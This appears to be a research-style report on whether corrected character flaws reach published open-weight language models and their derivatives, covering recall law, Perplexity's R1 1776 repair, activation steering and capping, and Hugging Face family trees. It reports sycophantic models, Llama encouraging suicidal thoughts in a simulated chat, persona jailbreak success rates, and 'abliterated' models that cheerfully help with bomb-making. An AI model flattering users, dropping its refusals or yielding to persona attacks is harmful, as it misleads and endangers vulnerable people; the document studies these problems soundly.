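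The drafters arrived at this limit in stages. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi's newsletter article on the amendments, quotes an earlier version that covered computers in the custody, control or possession of the original developer or of a computing cluster's operator. That version also excluded models obtained under a licence granted to anyone without negotiation, as open licences are. Zvi thought the bill had always been meant to work this way. Transformer's *Wiener* reports that the senator responded to fears that the bill would harm open-source AI with the same assurance, that the shutdown rule applied only to models in the developer's possession.

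Without this limit, the bill would have effectively banned publishing the weights of any model it covered, because a developer cannot shut down strangers' copies. The limit meant that a developer could have complied fully while thousands of downloaded copies kept running. The bill relied on duties before release to address those copies. It barred a developer from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A character flaw such as a tendency to flatter users would rarely have met that standard.

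The bill covered operators of computing clusters as well as developers. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, these operators would have needed the ability to shut down resources being used to train an advanced model. This might have stopped somebody from retraining a downloaded model on a large scale, but it would not have stopped anyone from running one at home.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He began his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) by stressing the state's lead in the AI industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he warned that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it targeted only large and expensive models. The next year's bill, SB 53, was milder on shutdowns. Committee amendments described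 in a later California State Assembly analysis would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but not to keep that ability.

### The European power to request a recall

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate", according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do a wide range of tasks. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

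The Act's explanatory notes, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, describe these requests as a way of enforcing the law. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

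Article 93 gives the Commission power over providers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. This includes those who supply a model for free as part of a commercial activity, so the Commission could send a request to a company such as Google or DeepSeek about weights it gave away. Someone who only downloads and runs the weights is not the model's provider, and Article 93 does not empower the Commission to make that person delete anything.

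It is less clear what a provider would have to do. The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, not for the models inside them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that an amending law of 2026 left both definitions unchanged. If the same meanings apply to models, withdrawing one would mean acting to keep it off the market. For an open-weight model, the provider would have to delete the official files, end its own service and perhaps ask other sites to remove their copies.

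Recall goes further, covering any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of a system or its removal from service, or aiming to disable it. A provider whose weights have been downloaded cannot guarantee any of these results, but it could try to achieve them by publishing a warning, writing to every host and business customer it knows of to ask them to stop using the model, and offering them a replacement. On this reading, a provider that made a serious effort would have complied even if many copies stayed in use. A court would probably avoid the alternative reading, that the provider must actually disable the copies, because doing so would be impossible.

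The definition also covers only systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist who talks to a downloaded companion model is therefore outside even the stated aim of a recall.

The Commission can also demand documents and information from a model's provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. This would help it identify the provider's commercial partners, but not everyone who has a copy of the model.

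It is unclear whether a bad character would be serious enough to justify a request. Under the Act, systemic risk includes negative effects on public health or on society as a whole, but the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A leading model that worsened mental illness on a large scale could arguably meet that test, while a smaller one with the same fault might not. However, the clause on withdrawal and recall does not itself mention systemic risk.

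As of early October 2026, when the power was only two months old, there appears to be no public record of the Commission using Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall any model. The US order against Fable 5 concerned a hosted model.

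## Replacing or repairing a published model

A developer that withdraws a flawed model usually has to offer a replacement, such as a corrected successor, or the people who depend on the model will keep their copies. Anyone else who has the weights can also retrain the model, or correct its behaviour while it runs, without waiting for the developer.

| Correction | Who makes it | What happens to people who do nothing |
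|---|---|---|
| Replacement: a new official version | The original developer | They keep the old version, unless they use a service whose owner switches |
| Repair by others: a corrected derivative | Anyone with the weights, suitable training data and enough computing power | They keep the faulty version, unless they use a service whose owner switches |
| Run-time correction: instructions, filters or steering | Whoever runs the model | Customers of that operator get the correction, and copies elsewhere stay as they were |

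### How long old versions stay in use

In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company released an updated version, R1-0528, at the end of May. This was an ordinary upgrade, not a correction of the model's character. GitHub (2025) began offering the new version to programmers about a week later and advertised better reasoning and efficiency. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, Zvi wrote that it seemed a solid improvement but that hardly anyone was talking about it.

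*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 open language models, lists 24.8 million downloads of R1 and 8.8 million of R1-0528 by 23 May 2026. R1 came out four months earlier and got far more publicity, so these totals do not prove that people kept choosing it after the update. DeepSeek's Hugging Face page provides better evidence. At a time when it already listed the later V3.1 and V3.2 models, the page showed 1.21 million downloads for R1 and 476,000 for R1-0528. These figures are unlabelled, but they are much too low to be lifetime totals and are probably monthly. If so, people were still downloading the old version about two and a half times as often as its replacement.

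Older models from Alibaba and Meta have also stayed popular. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and Qwen3 in April 2025. More than a year after Qwen3's release, its 8-billion-parameter model had 63 million downloads, compared with 133.8 million for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model tuned for conversation. Meta released few new models in the year to March 2026, yet total downloads of its Llama family rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026.

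Llama did much worse on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies hosting the models. Lambert and Brand found that its share of the text processed by open models there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most used open models each month, so "zero" may mean that no Llama model made the list, but the fall was still steep. Customers of a hosting service can often change models by editing a line of code, which may be why they moved so much faster than downloads suggest. They were also moving to better models from other companies, and would have less reason to switch to a successor whose only change is that it flatters people less.

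### What download counts leave out

Repeated automated downloads inflate these totals, as they may for gpt-oss-120b, while a company that saves a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. The totals also exclude downloads from other sites. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but report that the available usage data follow the same broad trends as downloads. Download totals are therefore better suited to comparing large model families than to estimating how many people have switched from one version to another.

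The totals also depend heavily on the method of counting. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) reported more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, which exceeds Lambert and Brand's figure for all Llama models over more than two years. Praas and colleagues took their data from a public dashboard. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), the study behind that dashboard, warns that the public data are less precise than the deduplicated internal data it used.

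Hugging Face (2026) reports that engagement with open models usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. But about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, so the average is weak evidence about R1 or Llama. Even after downloads stop, people who already have a model may keep using it.

These figures show that people keep making new copies of an old version long after its successor appears, even when both are free. But none of them is enough to calculate what share of a flawed model's use continues after a fix is available.

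Download tools can speed up replacement by changing which version they supply. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, did this after the R1 update. Willison found that the same command downloaded an 8-billion-parameter R1 model built on Llama one week and one built on Qwen3 the next. Users kept the old model unless they ran the command again. Willison disliked the change because the same label now referred to a completely different base model.

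### Perplexity's repair of R1

Users can also get a correction that the original developer never offers. R1 refused many questions about Chinese politics or answered them with stock praise for China, often skipping its usual reasoning in both cases. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that this happened even when people ran the model on their own machines instead of using DeepSeek's website.

Perplexity, a company that runs an AI search engine, wanted the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 without the censorship. According to eWeek, the company said it could not use the model until it had dealt with the bias. In February 2025 it released a retrained version called R1 1776, named after the year of American independence. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's permission because R1 was released under the MIT licence.

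The model card for Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the tests but not the training data. Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 examples in several languages on sensitive subjects. Human annotators and language models then judged how likely R1 1776 was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity concluded that the model was fully "uncensored" and matched R1 on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

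In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues independently checked a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters instead of 671 billion. They wrote the opening of the model's reasoning, for example a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics, and let the model continue. They chose this method because a fixed list of questions can miss topics nobody thought to include. They then tested each topic the model named, without the planted opening, by having the model write six requests for help on the topic and try to answer them. If it refused at least half the time, they counted the topic as forbidden and used it to search for others.

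The repair worked at full precision. But when Rager and colleagues tested a quantised copy, with the weights stored in 8 bits instead of 16, it refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the full-precision model would discuss. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the quantised copy declined without reasoning first. A plausible explanation is that Perplexity's retraining had changed the weights only slightly, and rounding them undid part of the change.

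Perplexity, which had built the repair, had made the same mistake itself. One of its engineers confirmed to the researchers that its paid service for programmers was running the quantised version, although the company had evaluated the full-precision one. Customers were therefore getting a model that still had the fault. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

This check covered refusals, so a model that answered every question but repeated the Chinese government's position could have passed it. The result therefore supports Perplexity's claim about evasion better than its claim that the model is unbiased. R1 1776 is also based on the January version of R1. To combine its repair with the better reasoning of R1-0528, someone would have to retrain the newer model and test it again.

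Few people seem to have switched. The repaired model's page lists 57,030 downloads in one month, about a twentieth of the 1.21 million for the original R1, though the two counts may come from different months. People who use R1 mainly for mathematics had little reason to care about the repair, and others may never have heard of it.

### Instructions and filters at run time

Retraining a model as large as R1 takes expensive hardware. Changing its instructions or putting a filter around it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their hosted models, is cheaper, but everyone who runs a copy has to set this up separately.

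Instructions in a system prompt are also easy to override. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to give three small open-weight models different personalities, such as sarcastic or loving. When they then asked the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, the models often reverted to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Similarly, if an operator tells a flattering model to be frank, the flattery could return when a user asks the model to be itself.

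### Persona vectors

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can read these and steer the model by changing them before its next calculation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in these activations.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. Starting from a description of a trait, such as flattery, the researcher collects the model's activations when it displays the trait and when it does not. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector, v. By checking how far the activations point along v during a conversation, an operator can monitor the trait. To change it, the operator alters the activations h at each step:

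h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. The weights stay the same, so the operator can undo the correction by setting α to zero.

Choosing α, the steering strength, is difficult. Maiya and colleagues cite earlier work, including research on persona vectors, in which models did worse on standard tests of ability as the steering grew stronger. In their own experiments, steered models sometimes exaggerated a trait until they stopped making sense. An operator therefore has to find a setting that reduces the flattery but keeps the answers useful.

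### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents its default character as a whole. They used the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. Each model answered the same questions normally and while playing up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of these averages from the normal assistant's activations. The resulting direction, called the assistant axis, indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

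All three models stayed close to that character when helping simulated users with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a user in simulated distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor, τ, on the activations' position along the axis:

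h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position on it. If the position is above the floor, τ, the second term is zero and the position doesn't change. If it is below, the formula raises it to τ. This method, called activation capping, doesn't change most ordinary answers, whereas a constant push along a persona vector affects all of them.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with prompts that assign the model a persona to elicit harmful answers. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models. A 60% cut from those rates would still leave about 26% to 35% of the prompts working.

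Capping holds a model near its default character. This helps with a flaw discovered late if the model behaves badly only when it drifts from that default. But if the default character is too flattering, as GPT-4o's was after the April 2025 update, capping could help preserve the flaw. A persona vector for flattery would then be a better tool.

Operators may also have to recalibrate the cap for users who speak different languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that caps calibrated in English on Qwen 3 32B do not transfer to other languages. A company that used the published cap for a service in another language could leave some drift uncorrected or interfere with normal answers.

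### Retraining a character

Maiya and colleagues also developed a way to train a new character into a model's weights. Large AI companies already do this, but *Open Character Training* was the first paper to publish a full method with code. The researchers applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, giving each model 11 characters, one at a time.

The researchers begin with about ten first-person statements that describe the character. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts while following these statements, and the model they want to change answers the same prompts normally. They then train the second model to prefer GLM 4.5 Air's answers to its own. Next, the newly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers train it further on that text and end up with an adapter.

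The new characters were fairly durable. In one test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the retrained one continued it. A classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1 at recognising the intended character from the continuation, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 when the researchers left out the self-written text. A language model judging coherence, GLM 4.5 Air, also preferred the retrained models' answers to steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons. However, GLM 4.5 Air had also supplied the training answers, so it may have favoured its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

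They conclude that the method does little or no harm to ability, except with a malicious character that they trained to mislead people. This is broadly right except on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods. Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a character meant to tell hard truths and to 47.4% with a loving one. Llama's score fell by three points with the first character and hardly changed with the second, while Gemma's rose slightly with both. So a model retrained to sound more candid can become less accurate, and anyone repairing a character should test for that separately.

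All of these models are small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The experiments show that people outside the big companies can change a model's character substantially, but not how well the method would remove a specific fault from a model the size of R1.

### Why outsiders need the weights

A customer of a hosted model normally receives only its answers. Steering a model requires access to its activations while it runs, which anyone running the model on their own hardware has. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the company decides what they may change and can withdraw the service. Lu and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, could study models from Google, Alibaba and Meta because those companies had published the weights.

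An advantage of open release is that users can repair a fault that the developer denies or considers harmless. Customers of a hosted model can complain, write around the fault in their prompts or leave. Access to the weights also lets people make a character worse, as Maiya and colleagues did when they trained a malicious one for research, and it lets whoever repairs the model decide what counts as a fault.

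### Why a fix does not reach derivatives

Correcting a published model does not change its existing derivatives. If the original weights are W and fine-tuning changes them by D, the fine-tuned model's weights are W + D. They remain W + D after the developer publishes corrected weights W′, so the fine-tuned model keeps whatever it inherited from the original.

The owner could try adding the same change to the new parent, giving W′ + D. But training fitted D to the old parent, W, so D may work badly with W′ or bring back the behaviour that the developer removed. Loading an old adapter onto a corrected base model carries the same risks. Repeating the fine-tuning on W′ is safer, if the owner still has the data and is willing to pay for the computing.

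Other derivatives need different work. The maker of a quantised copy has to convert the corrected weights again and, as R1 1776 showed, test both the new copy and the original. The maker of a merge has to combine the component models again, and any of them may have the fault. The maker of a distilled model has to collect new answers from the corrected teacher and train on them.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published six smaller models distilled from R1, two built on Llama and four on Qwen. When it updated R1 to R1-0528, it published one new distilled model, built on Qwen3, and left the six old ones unchanged. Its Hugging Face page dates their last update to February, three months before R1-0528. In the same apparently monthly figures that put R1 at 1.21 million downloads, the six old models together had about 7.9 million and the new one had 509,000. If R1-0528 had corrected a character flaw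 that the six old models shared, most people downloading a distilled R1 would still have received a model with the flaw.

An owner could instead repair the derivative directly by steering it or retraining its character. This avoids rebuilding the derivative but requires new tests, because a persona vector or cap that works on the parent may not work on a model whose activations have changed. Either way, the owner first has to learn that the parent had a fault and check whether the derivative has it too.

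## How derivatives multiply and keep a character in use

A fault in a popular model could affect the owners of thousands of derivatives, many of whom may not know which model theirs came from. The original developer cannot warn them all, because nobody has a complete list of a model's derivatives.

### How one release becomes a family tree

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 146 derivatives of IBM's open-weight model Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face, a fairly small family. Five fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies came directly from IBM's model. Of these 18, only two fine-tunes had derivatives of their own, and the other 128 models all descend from those two.

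Most model families grow through fine-tunes, because quantised copies and adapters are far less likely to have derivatives of their own. One person might train a model to write better code, a second might compress the result for laptops, and a third might merge the uncompressed version with a model from another family. Each publishes under their own name. People also upload unaltered copies, as they did after Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2.

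A correction gets harder to adopt with each generation of derivatives. Suppose three people have fine-tuned a model in turn, each building on the previous version, by the time the developer publishes corrected weights. The last person probably has the data to repeat only their own fine-tuning, so the other two would have to redo theirs first, and either may have lost interest long ago.

### A study of 1.86 million models

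Laufer and colleagues collected data on the 1.86 million models listed on Hugging Face in mid-2025. People who upload a derivative can tag it with its parent's name and how they altered it. The researchers used these tags to build family trees of models. They also downloaded the model cards, in which publishers describe their models. About two-thirds of the models had one.

Some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations, but in many families most derivatives were made directly from one model. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If a developer discovers a fault after the fast period, most of the family already exists.

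To measure family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, the short text that records such things as a model's task, licence and languages. They turned each text into a list of numbers, one for each term, and gave rare terms more weight. The similarity of two models with lists a and b is:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This score equals 1 when the weighted terms appear in the same proportions in both texts and 0 when the texts share no terms. The researchers used samples of fine-tuned models because the data contained almost 120 million pairs of siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent).

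Related models resembled each other much more than models picked at random did. Siblings were, on average, more like each other than like their parent. Random changes would have produced the opposite result, since each sibling would have moved away from the parent in its own direction. Laufer and colleagues infer that fine-tuning tends to change models in similar ways.

The software people use may explain some of this. About 30% of derivatives have text labeled as automatically generated, which Laufer and colleagues attribute to the programs used to make fine-tunes and adapters. Two people who use the same program could end up with similar tags even if they changed their models in different ways.

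In about 15% of 320,065 recorded links between parent and child models, the child had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. When children of models under Google's Gemma licence changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Gemma licence forbids sexual chatbots, among other uses, while Apache 2.0 and MIT have no such rule. According to a later abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, these changes often violate the original licence. Relabelling a model does not cancel Google's terms, but someone who downloads it may never learn of them.

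Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters of text, so a warning about the parent's character could easily be left out of the child's card.

In 23% of links, the parent and child models had different tasks. A model retrained to sort documents may no longer have conversations in which it could flatter users.

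All of these "traits" are facts that people or their software recorded about the models. Laufer and colleagues did not test how the models behaved. Models with nearly identical metadata could have quite different characters; for example, a flattering parent could have a blunt child with the same tags. The study maps where an inherited character might turn up, but it does not show whether derivatives inherit it.

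### The totals in 2026

By late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models, about 72% more than Laufer and colleagues had collected some 15 months earlier. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent breakdown. The team retrieved records for 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and found a parent model for 750,495 (29%). After removing faulty links, they counted 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantised models and 14,455 merges.

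Merges are rare, but they can join previously unrelated families, so two models in the same connected group may not share an ancestor. The largest such group in this network contained 299,490 models, including descendants of older models such as GPT-2 as well as Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B.

Qwen has one of the largest families of derivatives. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the company's autumn figures, the number had passed 170,000 by the end of November. If the company counted the same way both times, the family grew by about half in a little over eight months. But in March Hugging Face also counted more than 200,000 models tagged "Qwen", so the total depends heavily on which models count as derivatives.

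People also keep building on an old parent after someone has published a changed version of it. Wei and colleagues measured this for 29,286 models that had both a parent and derivatives of their own. For each one, they looked at new models released in the following 90 days and calculated:

MDI = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

X is the number of new models built on the changed version but not its parent, Z the number built on the parent but not the changed version, and Y the number built on both. The index runs from −1, when all developers stay with the parent, to 1, when they all move to the changed version. The average was −0.53. If a single changed version had that score and no overlap, about a quarter of the new models would be built on it and the rest on its parent.

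This is discouraging for anyone who repairs a model and hopes that others will build on the repair. But it is weak evidence about repairs, because few of these models can have been repairs and because the parent is often a famous model that would attract more derivatives than any one of its children.

### Why a developer cannot list the descendants

Many uploaders do not record a parent model. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) found that only 2.79% of 1.8 million models on Hugging Face had a model tree, the site's display of how a model is related to others. About 550,000 had no metadata beyond a name, and nearly 400,000 more were empty. Some models without a recorded parent are originals, but the tags alone do not show which.

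Researchers using the same kind of records report very different totals. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026), which reused the mid-2025 data, reports 3.02 million parent–child links. Wei and colleagues kept 682,785 from a later and larger collection. The difference is too large to reflect a real change in the number of derivatives, so it probably comes from how they counted.

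A recorded parent can also be wrong or incomplete. The uploader may make a mistake, hide the model's origin or name only a distant ancestor. OctoAI labelled WizardLM-2 "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", which identified the model Microsoft's team started from but not WizardLM-2 itself. Laufer and colleagues also treated different sizes of Qwen1.5 as separate families, because each size had its own base model. If a developer trained several sizes in the same way and gave them the same fault, a search through one size's descendants would miss the others.

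Merges complicate the record further because they can have several parents. When Laufer and colleagues measured the depth of family trees, they kept only the first parent listed for each merge. If a flawed model came second on that list, the merge would not appear among that model's descendants.

Many derivatives never appear in public. A bank that fine-tunes a model for its own staff has no reason to publish it, and someone who changes a companion model at home may not think of the result as a derivative.

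Distillation does not copy a model's weights, so comparing weights cannot show which model a distilled one learned from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights. By that definition, the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 belong to the Llama and Qwen families, and R1 does not count as their ancestor.

### What tracing tools can recover

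Exact copies are the easiest to find. A program can calculate a hash, a short code that in practice identifies a file's exact contents, and compare it with the hashes of files elsewhere. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German article, reports that by 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories in which a security company had found malicious model files. KIberblick's staff compared hashes, without needing to download the model, and found that one of the files was still available from Ollama, where the page showed 173 downloads.

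Hashes work only for public files that nobody has altered. Quantising or fine-tuning a model changes its files and therefore their hashes.

Researchers can recover some missing family links from other text. Rahman and colleagues followed links between web pages on Hugging Face and searched model cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2". Their network included about 334,000 models, less than a fifth of those on the site. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, human annotators read model cards, repositories and papers to find a model's parent. Annotators can catch information that a program might miss, but they cannot read millions of cards or find a parent that the model's owner never recorded.

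Other tools compare the models themselves. Wei and colleagues describe one that finds undocumented family links by representing how models function, and another that compares models' internal responses to small disturbances. These tools could help a developer check a suspicious public model, but private copies and merges remain difficult to trace for the reasons Casper and colleagues gave.

### Variants with a deliberately different character

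Some people fine-tune models to role-play convincingly as a fictional villain, friend or romantic partner. These models are hard to count because the site's task labels generally put them under "text generation", along with models for writing code or summarising reports, and many publishers supply no label at all. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports usable task labels for only 49.2% of the models in its dataset.

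Models that no longer refuse harmful or inappropriate requests are easier to count, because their makers often advertise the change. Stokel-Walker's article for Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), reported that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", about 0.2% of all its models. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US public radio network NPR republished by WXXI News, reported more than 6,000 "abliterated" models in May, up from about 600 in 2024. The two articles used different labels, so the difference between their figures does not measure growth from May to July.

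The labels are also vague. Perplexity called its repaired version of R1 "uncensored" because it no longer avoided Chinese politics, which is different from being willing to help with a bombing.

Removing a model's refusals can leave other parts of its character in place. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some models altered this way have a "bubbly persona" and cheerfully praise a user's idea of making a bomb. He worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact. His account is an impression rather than a measurement, but it shows how removing refusals can make another trait more dangerous, since cheerfulness does little harm in a model that refuses such requests.

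People also have legitimate reasons to use these models. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and Hunter said police could use them to simulate terrorists. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. He also argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals does not necessarily break that rule, and the company has enforced it unevenly. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for offensive cyber operations. According to Stokel-Walker, the same person still offered another version without refusals, and other people's models advertised for cyberattacks remained on the site.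 The company did not answer his question about why it had removed one and not the others.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone is different. A consistent policy would therefore make some difference, but it would not bind other sites. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when the image-model site Civitai banned models for creating likenesses of real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

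### Preserving, multiplying and spreading a character

An old model file on a laptop preserves the model's character for as long as the owner can run it. Derivatives multiply the character if they inherit it, but even ten thousand fine-tunes would not spread it if nobody used them. The character spreads when more people encounter it, which can happen without any new models. For example, a companionship app with a million users could spread a flattering character widely from a single copy.

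Repository counts measure how many derivatives exist, but not how much people use them. Most repositories get very little use, although Hugging Face's figures differ on how little. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the company's summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 total downloads by the end of July, compared with about half in the spring report. The share could not have risen that much even if every model added between the reports had gone almost unused, so the two reports must have counted differently.

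Download counts are a better guide to spread, although they include repeated and automated downloads. In late October, DeepSeek's own Hugging Face page for a recent version of V4.1 Flash showed 117,000 downloads, while another group's compressed version showed 1.38 million. One uncensored variant of Qwen3.8-27B had 1.73 million, compared with 7.52 million for the original. Hugging Face did not state what period the counts covered, and it may count different file formats differently. Still, these figures suggest that many people get a model from someone other than its developer.

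Usage figures give more direct evidence of whether a character stays in use. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes a report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The report found that OpenRouter was handling 25 trillion tokens a week, with an open model as the largest single source. But tokens measure the amount of text rather than the number of people, and a program writing code all night can produce more text than hundreds of people talking about their problems. Mozilla also found that only 51% of developers who use open models get them into production, so many derivatives may never reach the public.

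A developer that cannot list every descendant of its model could still write to the owners of the most popular ones, because downloads are concentrated in a small share of repositories. 华尔街见闻 reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. That is about 44,000 across the whole site, and far fewer in any one family. Popular models also tend to have better documentation, according to research reviewed in *Learning From the Best* (2026), which makes their parents easier to identify. Some owners would probably adopt a correction, but those who made a variant because they disliked the original character may not want the developer's new one either.

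## Which parts of a character pass to derivatives

If a developer discovers that its published chat model flatters users, the owner of a fine-tune of that model cannot tell from its ancestry alone whether to worry. Many unrelated models also flatter people, so a fine-tune that does may have learned to do so from its own training data.

Inheritance therefore has to involve a comparison. A derivative has inherited a trait if it shows the trait more often than a comparable model made from another parent. Suppose someone applies the same fine-tuning to two parents, A and B, and p is the rate at which each resulting model shows the trait:

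inherited part = p(derivative of A) − p(derivative of B)

In a hypothetical example, parent models A and B receive the same fine-tuning. If A's derivative flatters in 35% of test conversations and B's in 10%, then 25 percentage points come from A. If the rates are 35% and 34%, nearly all the flattery comes from the fine-tuning or from something both parents share.

Fine-tuning can leave a trait of the parent model intact, weaken it, or create a trait the parent never showed. All three can happen in one derivative, which might, for example, keep its parent's cheerful tone but lose some of its caution.

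### Traits that persist

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran almost exactly this comparison in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset each model's developers had used to fine-tune it. They fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset, using three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number sways a decision. To measure it, they asked a model to choose an allocation level, asked again after mentioning 74%, and converted the difference between its answers into a score from −1 to 1.

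Each model has a profile made up of its 32 scores. Models with the same pretrained parent had more similar profiles than models with the same instruction data, and changing the random seed made only a small difference.

Itzhak and colleagues trained these models with adapters, which might exaggerate the parent's influence, but they found the same pattern in fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B whose makers had updated all the weights. The bigger limitation is that anchoring is quite different from flattery or candour. Still, the study shows that a parent can recognisably influence how its derivatives make decisions, which makes it plausible that other dispositions persist too.

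### Building on the pretrained or the chat version

Developers often publish both a pretrained model and a chat version fine-tuned for conversation. A derivative can start from either, and the choice may greatly affect how sycophantic the derivative is.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) compares the two versions in five model families. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. In the simplest case, the user says they think the answer is C. Other cues include worked examples with wrong answers and a faked earlier reply from the model. An answer counts as a flip if the model is right without the cue but gives the wrong answer the cue suggests when the cue is present.

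| Model family | Flips, pretrained version | Flips, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These counts may exaggerate the gap, because a model that can answer fewer questions has fewer answers that can flip. OLMo 2 provides better evidence because its developers also published versions from intermediate stages of training. Among questions that the model could answer without the cue, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the pretrained version to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example answers. This was the largest change between any two published stages, though it comes from only one lineage.

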